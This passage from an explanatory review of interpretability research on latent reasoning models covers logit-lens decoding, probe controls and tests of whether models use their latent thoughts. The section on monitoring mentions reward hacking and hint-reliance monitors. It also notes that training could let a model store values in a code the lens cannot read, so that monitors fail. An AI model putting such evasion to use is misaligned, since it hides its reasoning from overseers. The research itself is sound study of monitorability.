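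Part of the gap between right and wrong answers comes from how the search works. It can succeed only if the correct answer is among the top ten tokens at the answer position. This is always true when the model answers correctly, but it holds for only 46.5% to 56.0% of wrong answers. Among the wrong answers that meet this requirement, the search succeeds somewhere between 43% and 77% of the time. These bounds come from dividing the lowest success rate by the highest share of eligible cases, and the highest rate by the lowest share. They are much closer to the 65% to 93% for correct answers than the unadjusted success rates are.

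Differences in difficulty may explain part of what remains. Cywinski and colleagues' results fit this. Their templates all needed the same three steps, and in that more uniform set the intermediate values decoded strongly whether or not the answer was right. But the two studies measured different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe regard their figures as a lower bound, and some of the failures they examined support this. In one, the model had merged two steps of the gold trace into a single sum. In another, it seemed to represent 30% as 30, while the gold trace had 30/100. In a third, the intermediate value 21 was missing but 210 and 2100 were present. A search that accepted such variants would find more real traces but also more chance matches, so it would need a new random baseline.

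### Proposing steps and checking them

The backward search requires knowing the solution in advance, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method, forward chaining, builds a trace from the latent thoughts alone. It takes the highest-ranked integer at each latent thought as the result of a step. It then lists every way to get that result by combining two or three numbers from the question, from earlier results or from an earlier thought's top tokens. To choose among these candidates, it tests each one three times by changing a number in the question, running the model again and checking whether the decoded result changes as it should if the candidate is correct. Finally, it works backwards from the answer to link the steps into a trace.

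In one problem, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. The solution is 22 − 5 = 17, then 22 + 17 = 39, then 39 × 10 = 390. CODI on Llama has seven latent vectors, numbered from 0, and number 2 decodes to 17. That could come from 22 − 5, but also from 5 + 22 − 10. The table follows the model through the edits, giving the highest-ranked integer at each thought:

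| Edit | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | Thought 2 | Thought 4 | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 17 | 17 | 39 | 390 | 390 |
| 22 → 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 41 | 410 | 410 |
| 5 → 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 | 40 | 400 | 380 |
| 10 → 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 | 39 | 780 | 780 |
| 22 → 21 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 37 | 367 | 370 |

The edits to the 5 and the 10 rule out 5 + 22 − 10, which passed one of its three tests. The subtraction passed all three of its own. A rule that requires only one pass would accept either step, so the stricter settings are more informative.

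Forward chaining requires the numbers in a problem to be distinct single tokens, which left 460 problems. For Coconut on GPT-2, the method found and verified a trace in 93% of correctly answered problems when each step had to pass one test, 84% with two tests and 67% with all three. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. Coconut's rates were up to 49 points lower on Llama than on GPT-2, while CODI's differed by at most 8 points between the two base models.

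These tests intervene on the question *X*. Changing the 5 to a 6 can affect the answer *Y* either directly or through the latent thoughts *H*. Checking whether the decoded number changes as predicted tests the arrow from *X* to *H* in the causal graph, but not the arrow from *H* to *Y*.

FORK would pass every test even though it never uses its stored sum. Changing the 5 to a 6 in the prompt (3 + 5) × 2 changes the stored sum from 8 to 9 and the answer from 16 to 18. Both changes are correct, so checking the answer as well as the readout would not reveal that the stored sum is unused.

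The same problem occurs in a real model on the question about Ali's medals. According to the verified trace, the model adds 22 to the decoded 17 to get 39. But in all five runs, 39 is already the highest-ranked integer at thought 1, one position before the 17 appears. The model may have computed 39 directly from the question, as 22 + 22 − 5, without using the 17.

The model answered incorrectly in two runs, but the decoded thoughts were consistent with the wrong answer in only one. When 22 became 21, thoughts 2 and 4 decoded correctly to 16 and 37, yet the model answered 367 instead of 370. When 5 became 6, thought 4 decoded to 40 instead of 38, and the model answered 400, which is ten times the wrong total. The wrong thought may have caused the wrong answer, or an earlier error may have caused both. Distinguishing these explanations would require changing the latent thought without changing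 the question.

### What a monitor can rely on

Dilgren and Wiegreffe call their evidence correlational and don't claim that the models use the traces they found. They argue that a plausible trace can still be useful, as written chain-of-thought has been. Chain-of-thought is not always faithful either, but it has helped researchers catch reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task.

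Decoded latent thoughts can suggest what went wrong when a model answers incorrectly. In another example, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she started with. The answer is 60, but Coconut answered 140. Its latent thoughts decode to 40 and then to 140, so it seems to have added the allowance to the 100 instead of subtracting it. A researcher can test this specific hypothesis by intervening.

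Verified traces can also help flag unreliable answers, even if they don't cause those answers. Suppose a model answers 300 questions and gets 100 right, and forward chaining verifies a trace for 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. That gap is close to the largest one Dilgren and Wiegreffe report. Of the 150 answers with a verified trace, 90 (60%) would be right, compared with only 10 (7%) of the 150 without one. A missing trace would therefore be a strong warning, but a verified trace would be only mildly reassuring. Forward chaining also takes a lot of compute, since each candidate step needs up to three extra runs. Before relying on it, one would want to know whether it flags wrong answers better than a signal that takes little compute, such as the probability the model gives its own answer.

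Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested readouts as monitors more directly. They first trained models to rely on hints to varying degrees. They then added a hint containing the correct answer to each question, such as "I think the answer is 1020", and asked monitors to detect when the hint had changed the model's answer. They scored each monitor by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random case where the model relied on the hint above a random case where it didn't, so 0.5 is chance.

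On maths problems, a monitor that read CODI's answer and its logit-lens tokens scored about 0.89, compared with 0.81 for one that read only the answer and 0.92 for one that read written reasoning. In written solutions, the researchers traced the signal to a mismatch between the answer and the last computed step, which contradicted each other in 79% of cases where the model had relied on the hint and 4% of the others. If CODI's readouts help for the same reason, they help because the answer did not come from the decoded calculation. A decoded value can therefore be useful for monitoring even when the model did not use it, as long as the value is not treated as the source of the answer.

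On commonsense questions, the decoded tokens added nothing. Many were unreadable fragments, and even written reasoning helped little, since a model can write plausible support for almost any answer. A probe on the hidden states at the answer did better than the text monitors in most cases. But when Ferreira and colleagues applied the probes to a second commonsense dataset, their scores fell from about 0.91 to 0.74 for CODI. They fell from about 0.78 to 0.53, barely above chance, for SIM-CoT, a variant of CODI trained so that a separate decoder can reconstruct a written step from each latent thought. On maths, most monitors scored only slightly worse on a new dataset.

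A correlational monitor is therefore reliable only to the extent that the cases it runs on resemble those used to calibrate it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe raise a related concern that models that learn latent reasoning without written solutions may be harder to read. Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, which may be why their latent thoughts decode into familiar steps.

Further training could also break the link between decoded values and correct answers. If training penalised FORK whenever its slot held an 8, FORK could store a 7 instead and still answer correctly. CHAIN multiplies whatever its slot holds, so the same change would make its answers wrong unless its later step changed too. But CHAIN could still avoid detection by storing the 8 in a code that the lens cannot read. Causal use therefore means that the model has to keep the information somewhere, but it does not guarantee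 that a readout will keep working.

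## When decoding succeeds although the model does not use what is decoded

FORK is an invented program that stores an 8 and never reads it, but trained networks can also hold information that does not affect their answers. Researchers encountered this problem with probes years before latent reasoning models existed. At first, they worried more about the probes than about the models.

### Control tasks and selectivity

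Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the hidden states and how much from the probe's own learning. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. As a control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. ELMo could not have learned these random labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which label belongs to which word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

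A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe could have got most of its score by memorising, even though the two were almost equally accurate on the real task. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points.

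*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks are unlike language. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible probe is a lookup table. Control tasks can also mislead for arithmetic, because a linear probe can add two stored magnitudes itself. If the control task gave each pair of numbers a random label, the probe could not memorise hundreds of labels from two magnitudes. It would fail the control and therefore look highly selective, even if the model had never added the numbers. High selectivity shows that a probe did not memorise its answers, but the probe may still have calculated them.

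Researchers now design controls for the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a written chain of thought will correct a wrong answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on the other.

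Even a perfect control of this kind would not show that the model uses the property, because FORK's 8 would pass it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) found that models encode properties their task does not need. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) cites Belinkov's 2022 review of probing for the point that decodability, selectivity and causal relevance are distinct, and that a probe result does not establish all three. Aswal and colleagues see a general tendency towards false positives in interpretability research. Méloux and colleagues (2026) call these false positives "dead salmons", after a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent activity in a dead fish.

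### Brackets and counting

Small artificial tasks make the question easier to answer, because researchers know which information a correct solution requires. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on balanced brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one that is still open. It does not need the nesting depth, which in this example runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0.

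The models were at least 98% accurate on brackets that closed ten or more positions after they opened. At a closing bracket, the second layer put about 98% of its attention or more on the matching opener. Probes could also recover the depth, and to some extent the distance between brackets in the nesting tree. Sharma and colleagues then interfered with each of these in turn:

| Intervention | Change in long-distance accuracy |
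|---|---|
| Remove the depth directions (harder versions of the task) | 0 points |
| Remove 8 of 64 dimensions, chosen by the distance probe | −1.5 points |
| Remove 8 of 64 dimensions, chosen at random | −48.5 points |
| Block attention to the matching opener | −96.7 points |
| Block attention to a random position | −1.4 points |

Removing eight dimensions at random can do a lot of damage, so the small effect of removing the distance directions is not simply due to a weak intervention.

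But "decodable and unused" oversimplifies this result. Distance was barely decodable. The probe's predictions correlated with the true distances at only 0.35, and their squared error was larger than that of always guessing the average. In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues also removed the probe's directions from the query and key vectors, which determine where attention goes. Attention to the matching opener then fell by 78 to 89 percentage points, and they conclude that the attention mechanism probably does use this information. Timing may explain the difference. They fitted the probes to hidden states from the last block, which the model computes after it has looked up the opener, so the model could have used the distance earlier even if it doesn't use it there.

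Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what can be decoded from a model and what the model uses. They trained a vision transformer, which treats each patch of an image as a token, to count up to ten black shapes, and it learned to do this perfectly. The model produces its answer from an extra token called CLS. They then compared an image containing shapes A and B with one containing only A.

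In the last layers, a linear probe could recover the total count from a single shape's token with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, but patching did change the answer. When Huang and Chang patched shape A's hidden state from the two-shape image into the one-shape image, the answer changed from 1 to 2, even though A was the same in both. By the middle layers, the count could also be decoded from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still writing to CLS in the middle layers, so a patch made there does not last.

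The middle-layer tokens seem to carry something coarser than a count. In a test with three shapes, patching one shape's state into an image that contained only that shape raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. A probe trained to predict the exact total would not detect such a signal. The probes also had only about 750 training images, which could have limited their accuracy, although the same number was enough in the last layers. The result is a reason not to ignore latent thoughts that decode to nonsense, which include most of CODI's thoughts in the team problem.

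### The search and scratchpad claims

Two readouts of latent reasoning models have drawn particular attention. One comes from ProsQA, a logic dataset that Hao and colleagues built to require planning. In a much shortened example, every dax is both a wug and a zug, all wugs are blickets, and Rex is a dax. The question is whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. The statements form a graph, and the solver has to find a path from Rex to one of the two options. The step from dax to zug is a dead end. A model that writes out its reasoning has to choose wug or zug before it has worked out which one leads to an answer.

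Hao and colleagues reported that Coconut can keep several possible next steps open at once. They stopped the latent reasoning before it finished, made the model continue in text, and looked at the probabilities of the possible next concepts. Early in the reasoning, the probability was spread over several branches, and later it concentrated on the branches that lead to the target. They compared this to breadth-first search, which explores all branches of a graph one level at a time.

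The other claim is that CODI uses its latent thoughts as a scratchpad to store intermediate values and reuse them in later steps. The evidence was mostly the decoded numbers described above, including the pattern in which every other latent thought holds a result.

Aswal and colleagues tested whether these patterns depend on the mechanisms that supposedly produce them. They trained Coconut and CODI on GPT-2 and compared them with four control models:

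- The pause-token model has the same format and staged training as Coconut, but no loop. Its thought positions hold learned tokens that are the same for every question.
- The perturbed-curriculum model keeps Coconut's loop but disrupts the order of training. In 30% of updates it trains on a stage other than the current one.
- The written-reasoning model is GPT-2 trained on ordinary worked solutions.
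- The base model is GPT-2 without any training on the task.

The last two never learned to use latent thoughts, so Aswal and colleagues forced thought positions on them and decoded those.

### What the controls reproduced on the graph task

For the search claim, they let each model take *k* thoughts, prompted it with the word "Every", and compared the probabilities of all concepts *k* links from the start. The table gives the share of problems in which the top-ranked candidate was a correct one:

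| GPT-2 model | 1 thought | 2 thoughts | 3 thoughts | 4 thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 65% | 63% | 85% | 93% |
| Pause tokens | 65% | 72% | 89% | 97% |
| Perturbed curriculum | 91% | 89% | 87% | 71% |
| CODI | 64% | 51% | 67% | 79% |
| Written reasoning | 84% | 71% | 65% | 70% |
| Base GPT-2 | 69% | 56% | 51% | 58% |

Coconut and the pause-token model both show the reported pattern, although the pause-token model has no loop to search with. The spread of probability over the candidates also narrows almost identically, from 0.47 to 0.14 for Coconut and from 0.51 to 0.13 for pause tokens, where 1 means that all candidates are equally likely. The perturbed-curriculum model has the loop but reverses the pattern, starting out confident and getting worse with depth. On Llama 3.2 1B, the pause-token model again matched Coconut, but the perturbed model no longer showed a clear reversal,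 so the match is better supported than the reversal.

After one thought, the candidates in the early "frontier" have a combined probability that rounds to 0.00 for both Coconut and the pause-token model. The spread over branches therefore ranks words that the model would almost never have written at that point. Base GPT-2, which cannot do the task, puts a correct candidate first slightly more often than Coconut does.

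A model could produce the later part of the pattern without searching. Suppose it works out the target while reading the question and retains it from then on. When a researcher tests concepts one link from the start, the target isn't among them, so the probability is spread fairly evenly across them. The target often is among the concepts four links away, and it then gets nearly all the probability. The readout would look like a search approaching the target, even though only the list of candidates had changed.

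The comparison with pause tokens shows that the pattern does not require recurrence, but it does not show whether Coconut uses its thoughts, since a pause-token model could also store useful information at its thought positions. Testing whether a model uses its thoughts requires an intervention. When Aswal and colleagues removed the thoughts on this task, only the perturbed-curriculum model lost any noticeable accuracy.

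### What the controls reproduced in arithmetic

For the scratchpad claim, Aswal and colleagues applied the logit lens to each thought and checked whether the decoded tokens included an intermediate value from the gold trace. The table compares this hit rate, averaged over all thought positions, with each model's accuracy on GSM8k:

| Model | Hit rate, GPT-2 | Accuracy, GPT-2 | Hit rate, Llama | Accuracy, Llama |
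|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 41.5% | 41.8% | 30.2% | 44.6% |
| Coconut | 45.4% | 35.7% | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Perturbed curriculum | 42.1% | 30.8% | 9.0% | 51.7% |
| Pause tokens | 62.1% | 26.4% | 58.2% | 26.8% |
| Written reasoning | 28.2% | 41.9% | 27.4% | 53.3% |
| Base model | 0.4% | 1.4% | 30.7% | 7.7% |

Models with more decodable values are not consistently more accurate, although we would expect them to be if those values drove the answers. On GPT-2, the pause-token model has the highest hit rate and the lowest accuracy of the four models with latent thoughts. On Llama, the perturbed-curriculum model is the most accurate latent model, but its hit rate is well below that of a base model with no training on the task. CODI's hit rate is about the same as the base model's.

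The alternating pattern also appears in models other than CODI. In CODI on GPT-2, the hit rate is about 75% at the first position, below 1% at the second, 73% at the third, and so on. Coconut also alternates, but its hit rate is high at the even positions. The written-reasoning model alternates more weakly, even though it never trained with latent thoughts. CODI does not alternate strictly on Llama.

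Two of the comparisons put CODI at an unnecessary disadvantage. The pause-token model's lead on GPT-2 comes from averaging over positions where CODI stores no results. At the four positions where CODI does store results, its hit rate averages 72%, higher than the pause-token model's 62%. Aswal and colleagues also tested whether each thought matches the solution step with the same number. CODI's match rate drops from 64% at the first thought to almost nothing, which they take as evidence against an ordered scratchpad. But if CODI writes a result only at every second thought, its second result belongs at the third thought, and the test would count it as out of order even if the sequence were perfect.

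These objections weaken the case against an ordered scratchpad in CODI on GPT-2. But decoding intermediate values from CODI still doesn't show that it uses them, because the controls also contain many correct intermediate values. This is unsurprising in the pause-token model, since each of its thought positions can attend to the question and has all twelve layers in which to add 3 and 5. The model can compute 8 at that position even if no later step uses the result.

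### Do latent thoughts hold several options at once?

The search claim includes a narrower claim, called superposition, that a single latent thought can hold several candidate next steps. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) looked for superposition in three kinds of model.

The first was an ordinary model running Soft Thinking, a method that needs no extra training and gives the model a weighted average of token embeddings at each step in place of one chosen token. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues replaced a blended token with its most likely component, the hidden states of QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, hardly changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996. This alone is weak evidence, because the blends were already close to single tokens, with an average entropy lower than that of a 95–5 split between two tokens. The researchers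 therefore also gave a smaller model, Pythia-1B, blends with equal weights. Its predictions still collapsed towards a single token in the last layers. The collapse did not occur in a copy of the model with random weights, and it grew stronger in the trained model during pretraining.

The second was Coconut, fine-tuned from pretrained models on ProsQA. In the GPT-2 version, the final target dominated the decoded concepts from the first step. In a model that wrote out its reasoning, the correct next concept dominated until the target replaced it at the end. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that Coconut finds the answer in a single pass over the question and then copies it through its latent thoughts. This fits the explanation above, in which only the list of candidates changes. Skipping all the latent thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point in any of the four models they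 tested.

That last figure also affects how to interpret some of the original evidence. Hao and colleagues found that as Coconut took more latent thoughts, it became more accurate on ProsQA and made up fewer links in the graph. But in their experiment, each additional thought also replaced one written step. GPT-2 made many of its mistakes in the written steps, so the improvement could have come from writing less.

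Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did find signs of superposition in the third kind of model, small transformers trained from scratch. Most of the thoughts' probability went to the correct next concept, and a substantial share went to its neighbours. These models also depended on their thoughts. Without them, a two-layer model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%.

Pretraining on text may not be what prevents superposition, because the models trained from scratch differed in several other ways. They solved a simplified version of ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 tokens. Their training also rewarded them at every step for predicting the next concept on the path, which the original Coconut objective does not do. A model trained with this reward that is unsure whether wug or zug comes next should give some probability to both. This is ordinary uncertainty about the next step, and only further tests could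 show whether the model goes on to explore both branches.

In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in arithmetic. They let a modified Coconut take some latent steps, sampled 100 written completions of the solution, and counted the distinct ones. For comparison, they fixed the same number of written steps and sampled the rest.

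| | After 1 latent step | After 1 written step | After 5 latent steps | After 5 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different next steps (average) | 18.8 | 3.7 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| Correct answer among 100 samples | 82% | 62% | 69% | 44% |
| Most common answer correct | 44% | 44% | 39% | 44% |

Latent steps leave more options open than written ones. Cui and colleagues argue that the model must be pruning, because the number of candidates shrinks after the second step, whereas a breadth-first search would accumulate more with depth. The shrinking alone doesn't contradict Hao and colleagues, who described a process that gradually eliminates wrong paths. Accuracy is a bigger problem for the search interpretation, because the most common answer is no more accurate than with written steps, and is less accurate after five steps. A model that had lost track of the calculation would also give many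 different continuations, and with 100 attempts some would be right by luck.

### The next word or the final answer

A probe can also predict a model's final answer before the model has settled on it. Researchers often train probes to make this prediction from the middle of the model's written reasoning, and treat success as a sign that the model has already decided. But Han and colleagues point out that just before a model writes a name, its hidden state has to contain whatever is needed to write that name. If the name happens to be the final answer, a probe will find the answer there whether or not the model has settled on it.

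To separate the two, they used puzzles with several candidate answers and took hidden states from just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate, before it had named the right one. They trained one probe on these states to predict the candidate about to appear and another to predict the final answer. The first was right 96.6% of the time, against a chance level of 23.4%. The second was right 22.1% of the time, against a chance level of 18.6%, a difference too small to pass the threshold they had set in advance. Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

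To test whether the second probe was too weak to find an answer that was present, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the correct answer to the hidden states. With the signal at a tenth of full strength, the probe's accuracy rose to 31.7%. The probe could therefore detect a fairly faint signal of that form, though the model might encode its answer in some other form.

The result did not hold for Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, where the final answer was much easier to decode than the next option the model would mention. The final-answer probe beat a baseline of always guessing the most common letter by 63 percentage points, compared with 23 for the next mention. It was well above its baseline even before the model had written any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe usually predicted the model's own answer rather than the correct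 one. The model, the task, the probe and the positions all differed between the two experiments, so it isn't clear what reversed the result. Han and colleagues tried to find out by testing each model on each task, but some of the probes failed to train and the comparison remains incomplete.

Coconut and CODI write nothing between the question and the answer, but both learned from written solutions in which "8" often comes next. A thought that decodes to 8 under the logit lens may therefore show only what the model would write at that point, rather than a value it will use in later calculations.

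Han and colleagues also tried to test causation in the puzzle setting. In one experiment, they pushed hidden states in the direction that the probe associated with a different candidate. To check the method, they first applied the push where the model writes its answer, because it should have an obvious effect there. It changed none of 400 answers, so they declared the experiment uninterpretable.

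In a second, exploratory experiment, Han and colleagues replaced the whole hidden state just before one candidate's name with the state from just before another's. The model then wrote the other name 70% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position in the same text. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of the 397 cases (about two), compared with 0.3% (about one) with no intervention. They had not decided in advance how small a difference would count as no effect, so they don't claim that the answer is insensitive to the swap. They also note that the 70% is close to what one should expect, since a complete hidden state taken from just before a name must contain what the later layers need to write it.

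## Removing latent thoughts: tests of necessity

If a model needs the 8 to reach 24, removing the 8 should make its answer wrong. Researchers can remove it in several ways, each of which leaves different information behind.

### What each method leaves in place

| Method | What the researcher does | What the model still has |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Ends latent reasoning after a few thoughts | The question and the thoughts so far |
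| Skipping | Deletes the thoughts or blocks attention to them | The question |
| Zeroing | Overwrites a thought with zeros | The question, the other thoughts and a blank position |
| Randomising | Overwrites a thought with noise, often of the usual size | The same, with a vector of plausible size in the position |
| Averaging | Overwrites a thought with its average over many problems | The same, plus whatever the thoughts share across problems |

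All five methods leave the question in place, so a model that loses its 8 can still add 3 and 5 again.

Overwriting a single thought may also leave a copy of the 8 behind. In Coconut and CODI, a latent thought is the top-layer output of one position and the input to the next. Zeroing the vector removes that input, but the lower-layer results at the position that computed it remain, and later positions can still use them through attention.

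The methods also differ in how unfamiliar they make the input. A model that always had six thoughts in training has never answered after two or received a vector of zeros, so it may answer incorrectly just because the input is unfamiliar.

### Early stopping

Dilgren and Wiegreffe took models trained with six latent thoughts and inserted the end marker after zero to five of them. They compared each early answer with the model's answer after all six, whether or not that answer was correct. The "first match" is the smallest number of thoughts that gives the same answer as all six, and the "stable match" is the smallest number after which the answer no longer changes. If a model's answers to the team problem after zero to six thoughts are 20, 24, 18, 24, 24, 24 and 24, the first match comes after one thought and the stable match after three.

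On two logic datasets, ProsQA and the simpler PrOntoQA, Coconut and CODI rarely needed any latent thoughts to reach a stable match, while models that wrote out their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of it. On GSM8k-Aug, a version of GSM8k with many more training problems, every model needed some of its reasoning, though the latent models needed a smaller share than the models that wrote theirs out.

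Questions in both logic datasets have two possible answers, so a guess would match the final answer half the time and a first match means little. A stable match from the start is better evidence, because six early answers all have to agree with the final one. Dilgren and Wiegreffe think the result contradicts the claim that Coconut solves these problems by searching through its latent thoughts. They allow that a model might still search while it reads the question, or when it can use its latent thoughts.

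*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* uses early stopping differently, counting a problem as solved once the model has answered correctly after any thought so far. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the count levelled off after a few thoughts, while on GSM8k it often kept rising up to the sixth. But this count can never fall, even if the model later changes a correct answer to a wrong one. Fresh random guesses among CommonsenseQA's five options at each of six stops would count as solving 74% of the questions. The early rise on CommonsenseQA may therefore partly reflect repeated attempts.

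### One model with three ways to answer

The original papers compared latent reasoning models with separate models that were trained without worked solutions and answered immediately. The researchers who decoded the team problem from CODI proposed a better control, a single model trained to answer in three ways. A marker after the question determines whether the model answers immediately, writes out its steps first, or produces six latent thoughts first. All three modes use the same weights and training data, so any difference in accuracy comes from what happens between question and answer.

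They trained such a model from Llama 3.2 1B on GSM8k and CommonsenseQA, and also tested it on two other sets of arithmetic word problems, MultiArith and SVAMP:

| Test set | Answers at once | Latent thoughts | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 36.7% | 41.6% | 42.1% |
| MultiArith | 67.8% | 83.3% | 80.4% |
| SVAMP | 45.8% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 67.2% | 66.9% | 64.8% |

Latent thoughts added about 5 points on GSM8k and 16 on MultiArith, and nothing on CommonsenseQA.

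Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained twelve models of this kind, one for each combination of method, base model and dataset. The next table shows how many points latent thoughts gained on GSM8k-Aug over three alternatives. The first is the separate model used in the older comparison, and the other two are modes of the same model.

| Model | Over a separate model that answers at once | Over the same model answering at once | Over the same model writing its steps |
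|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | +16.3 | −0.3 | −19.2 |
| Coconut, Llama | +5.6 | +0.9 | −29.3 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | +25.4 | +5.9 | −3.5 |
| CODI, Llama | +25.9 | −2.4 | −19.9 |

Most of the apparent benefit of latent thoughts disappeared in the fair comparison. On the two logic datasets, the latent and immediate modes were never more than 0.4 points apart. CODI on Llama went from a lead of almost 26 points to a deficit of 2.4. In the earlier experiment it gained 5 points from latent thoughts, so whether they help, and by how much, seems to depend on details of training.

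This is compatible with the early-stopping results, in which every model needed some of its thoughts on GSM8k-Aug. Early stopping takes a model that learned to answer after six thoughts and makes it answer without them, which it was never trained to do. A three-mode model has been trained to answer immediately, so it could learn to manage without thoughts. A model can therefore depend on its latent thoughts even if the same network, trained differently, would do equally well without them.

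### Removing all the thoughts, or one at a time

Aswal and colleagues removed every latent thought from their GPT-2 models at test time. They skipped the loop in Coconut, CODI and the perturbed-curriculum model, and dropped the learned tokens from the pause-token model. The tasks were ProsQA, a graph task, and GSM8k, an arithmetic task.

| Model | Graph task | Graph task, thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
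|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Perturbed curriculum | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

Removing the thoughts made almost no difference on the graph task, but it cut Coconut's accuracy on GSM8k arithmetic problems by more than three quarters, to 7.7%. That drop probably exaggerates how much the thoughts contribute. A GPT-2 model trained to answer immediately gets about 17% on GSM8k, so Coconut should have fallen only to about that level if removal had taken away just the benefit of latent reasoning. The other nine points may have been lost because the model had not learned to handle the resulting format.

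The perturbed-curriculum model scored more than eight points higher in arithmetic without its latent thoughts, a gain well outside the margin of error. It may have fallen back on writing out its reasoning steps. During training, this model kept returning to other stages of the curriculum, probably including the initial one, where solutions are entirely in text. GPT-2 with written reasoning scores 41.9% in arithmetic and 79.0% on the graph task, so a switch to text should raise this model's arithmetic score and lower its graph score, and both moved in that direction. Reading the model's outputs would show whether it switched to text.

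*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* uses a gentler test, zeroing only one thought at a time. On GSM8k, zeroing a thought changed the answer in around 10% to 20% of problems, or more, for several models. On CommonsenseQA, the rate was mostly below 10%. Some thoughts mattered more than others, and in several models the effect peaked in the middle of the sequence. Coconut's answers generally changed more often than CODI's on the same base model, and larger base models changed their answers less often.

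The difference between the two datasets fits the other evidence that arithmetic depends more on latent thoughts, but the answer format may also contribute. A slight disturbance to a calculation can easily change the resulting number, while a slight shift in the model's preferences among five options usually leaves its top choice the same.

### Influence that removal can miss

A model may use its latent thoughts when it has them and still be able to answer without them. For example, the invented program BACKUP recomputes its answer from the prompt when its slot is empty. Real language models have similar redundancy. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, a later layer often took over part of its function. They called this the "hydra effect".

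Removing thoughts one at a time can also mislead researchers when thoughts carry the same information. If the third and fourth thoughts both carried an 8, zeroing either one alone might change nothing, so each would look unnecessary, even though zeroing both would break the calculation.

Aswal and colleagues therefore asked whether thoughts that a model does not need could still affect its answer. For each latent thought, they computed the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which a small change to the vector would affect the model's error most. They collected these gradients over many problems and kept the few directions that accounted for 95% of their total energy (the sum of their squared lengths). They then split each thought *h* into a part *h*ᴮ that lies along these directions and a remainder *h*ᴿ, and rescaled the first part:

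*h* ← *h*ᴿ + α *h*ᴮ

Setting α to 0 removes the sensitive part of the thought, setting it to 1 leaves the thought unchanged, and larger values amplify the sensitive part by up to a factor of 100. The control experiment scales an equal number of random directions in the same way.

On the graph task, removing the sensitive part did not lower accuracy, and neither had removing whole thoughts for most of the models. But strongly amplifying the sensitive part changed the answers of Coconut and the pause-token model far more often than amplifying random directions did. In arithmetic, removing the sensitive part lowered accuracy in every model, while removing random directions had no effect. Aswal and colleagues conclude that latent thoughts influence answers to varying degrees, and that sorting them into "used" and "bypassed" is too crude.

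The graph result rules out the simplest version of FORK, the program that never reads its slot. Multiplying the 8 in FORK's slot by 100 would leave its answer at 16. In Coconut, the thoughts must affect the answer somehow.

It is less clear whether that route matters in normal use. A vector with parts amplified many times is unlike anything the model produces by itself, and Aswal and colleagues warn that such changes can push a model outside its usual range. The control also amplifies the same number of directions but doesn't match the size of the change. The amplification adds (α − 1) *h*ᴮ to the thought, so the change is larger if most of the thought lies along the sensitive directions.

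In another test, they ran the model on a different question and inserted the latent thoughts from the original one at normal strength. On the graph task, this did nothing to bring back the original answer. The thoughts can influence the answer on this task, but there is little evidence that they normally do.

### When the model needs a thought but not its content

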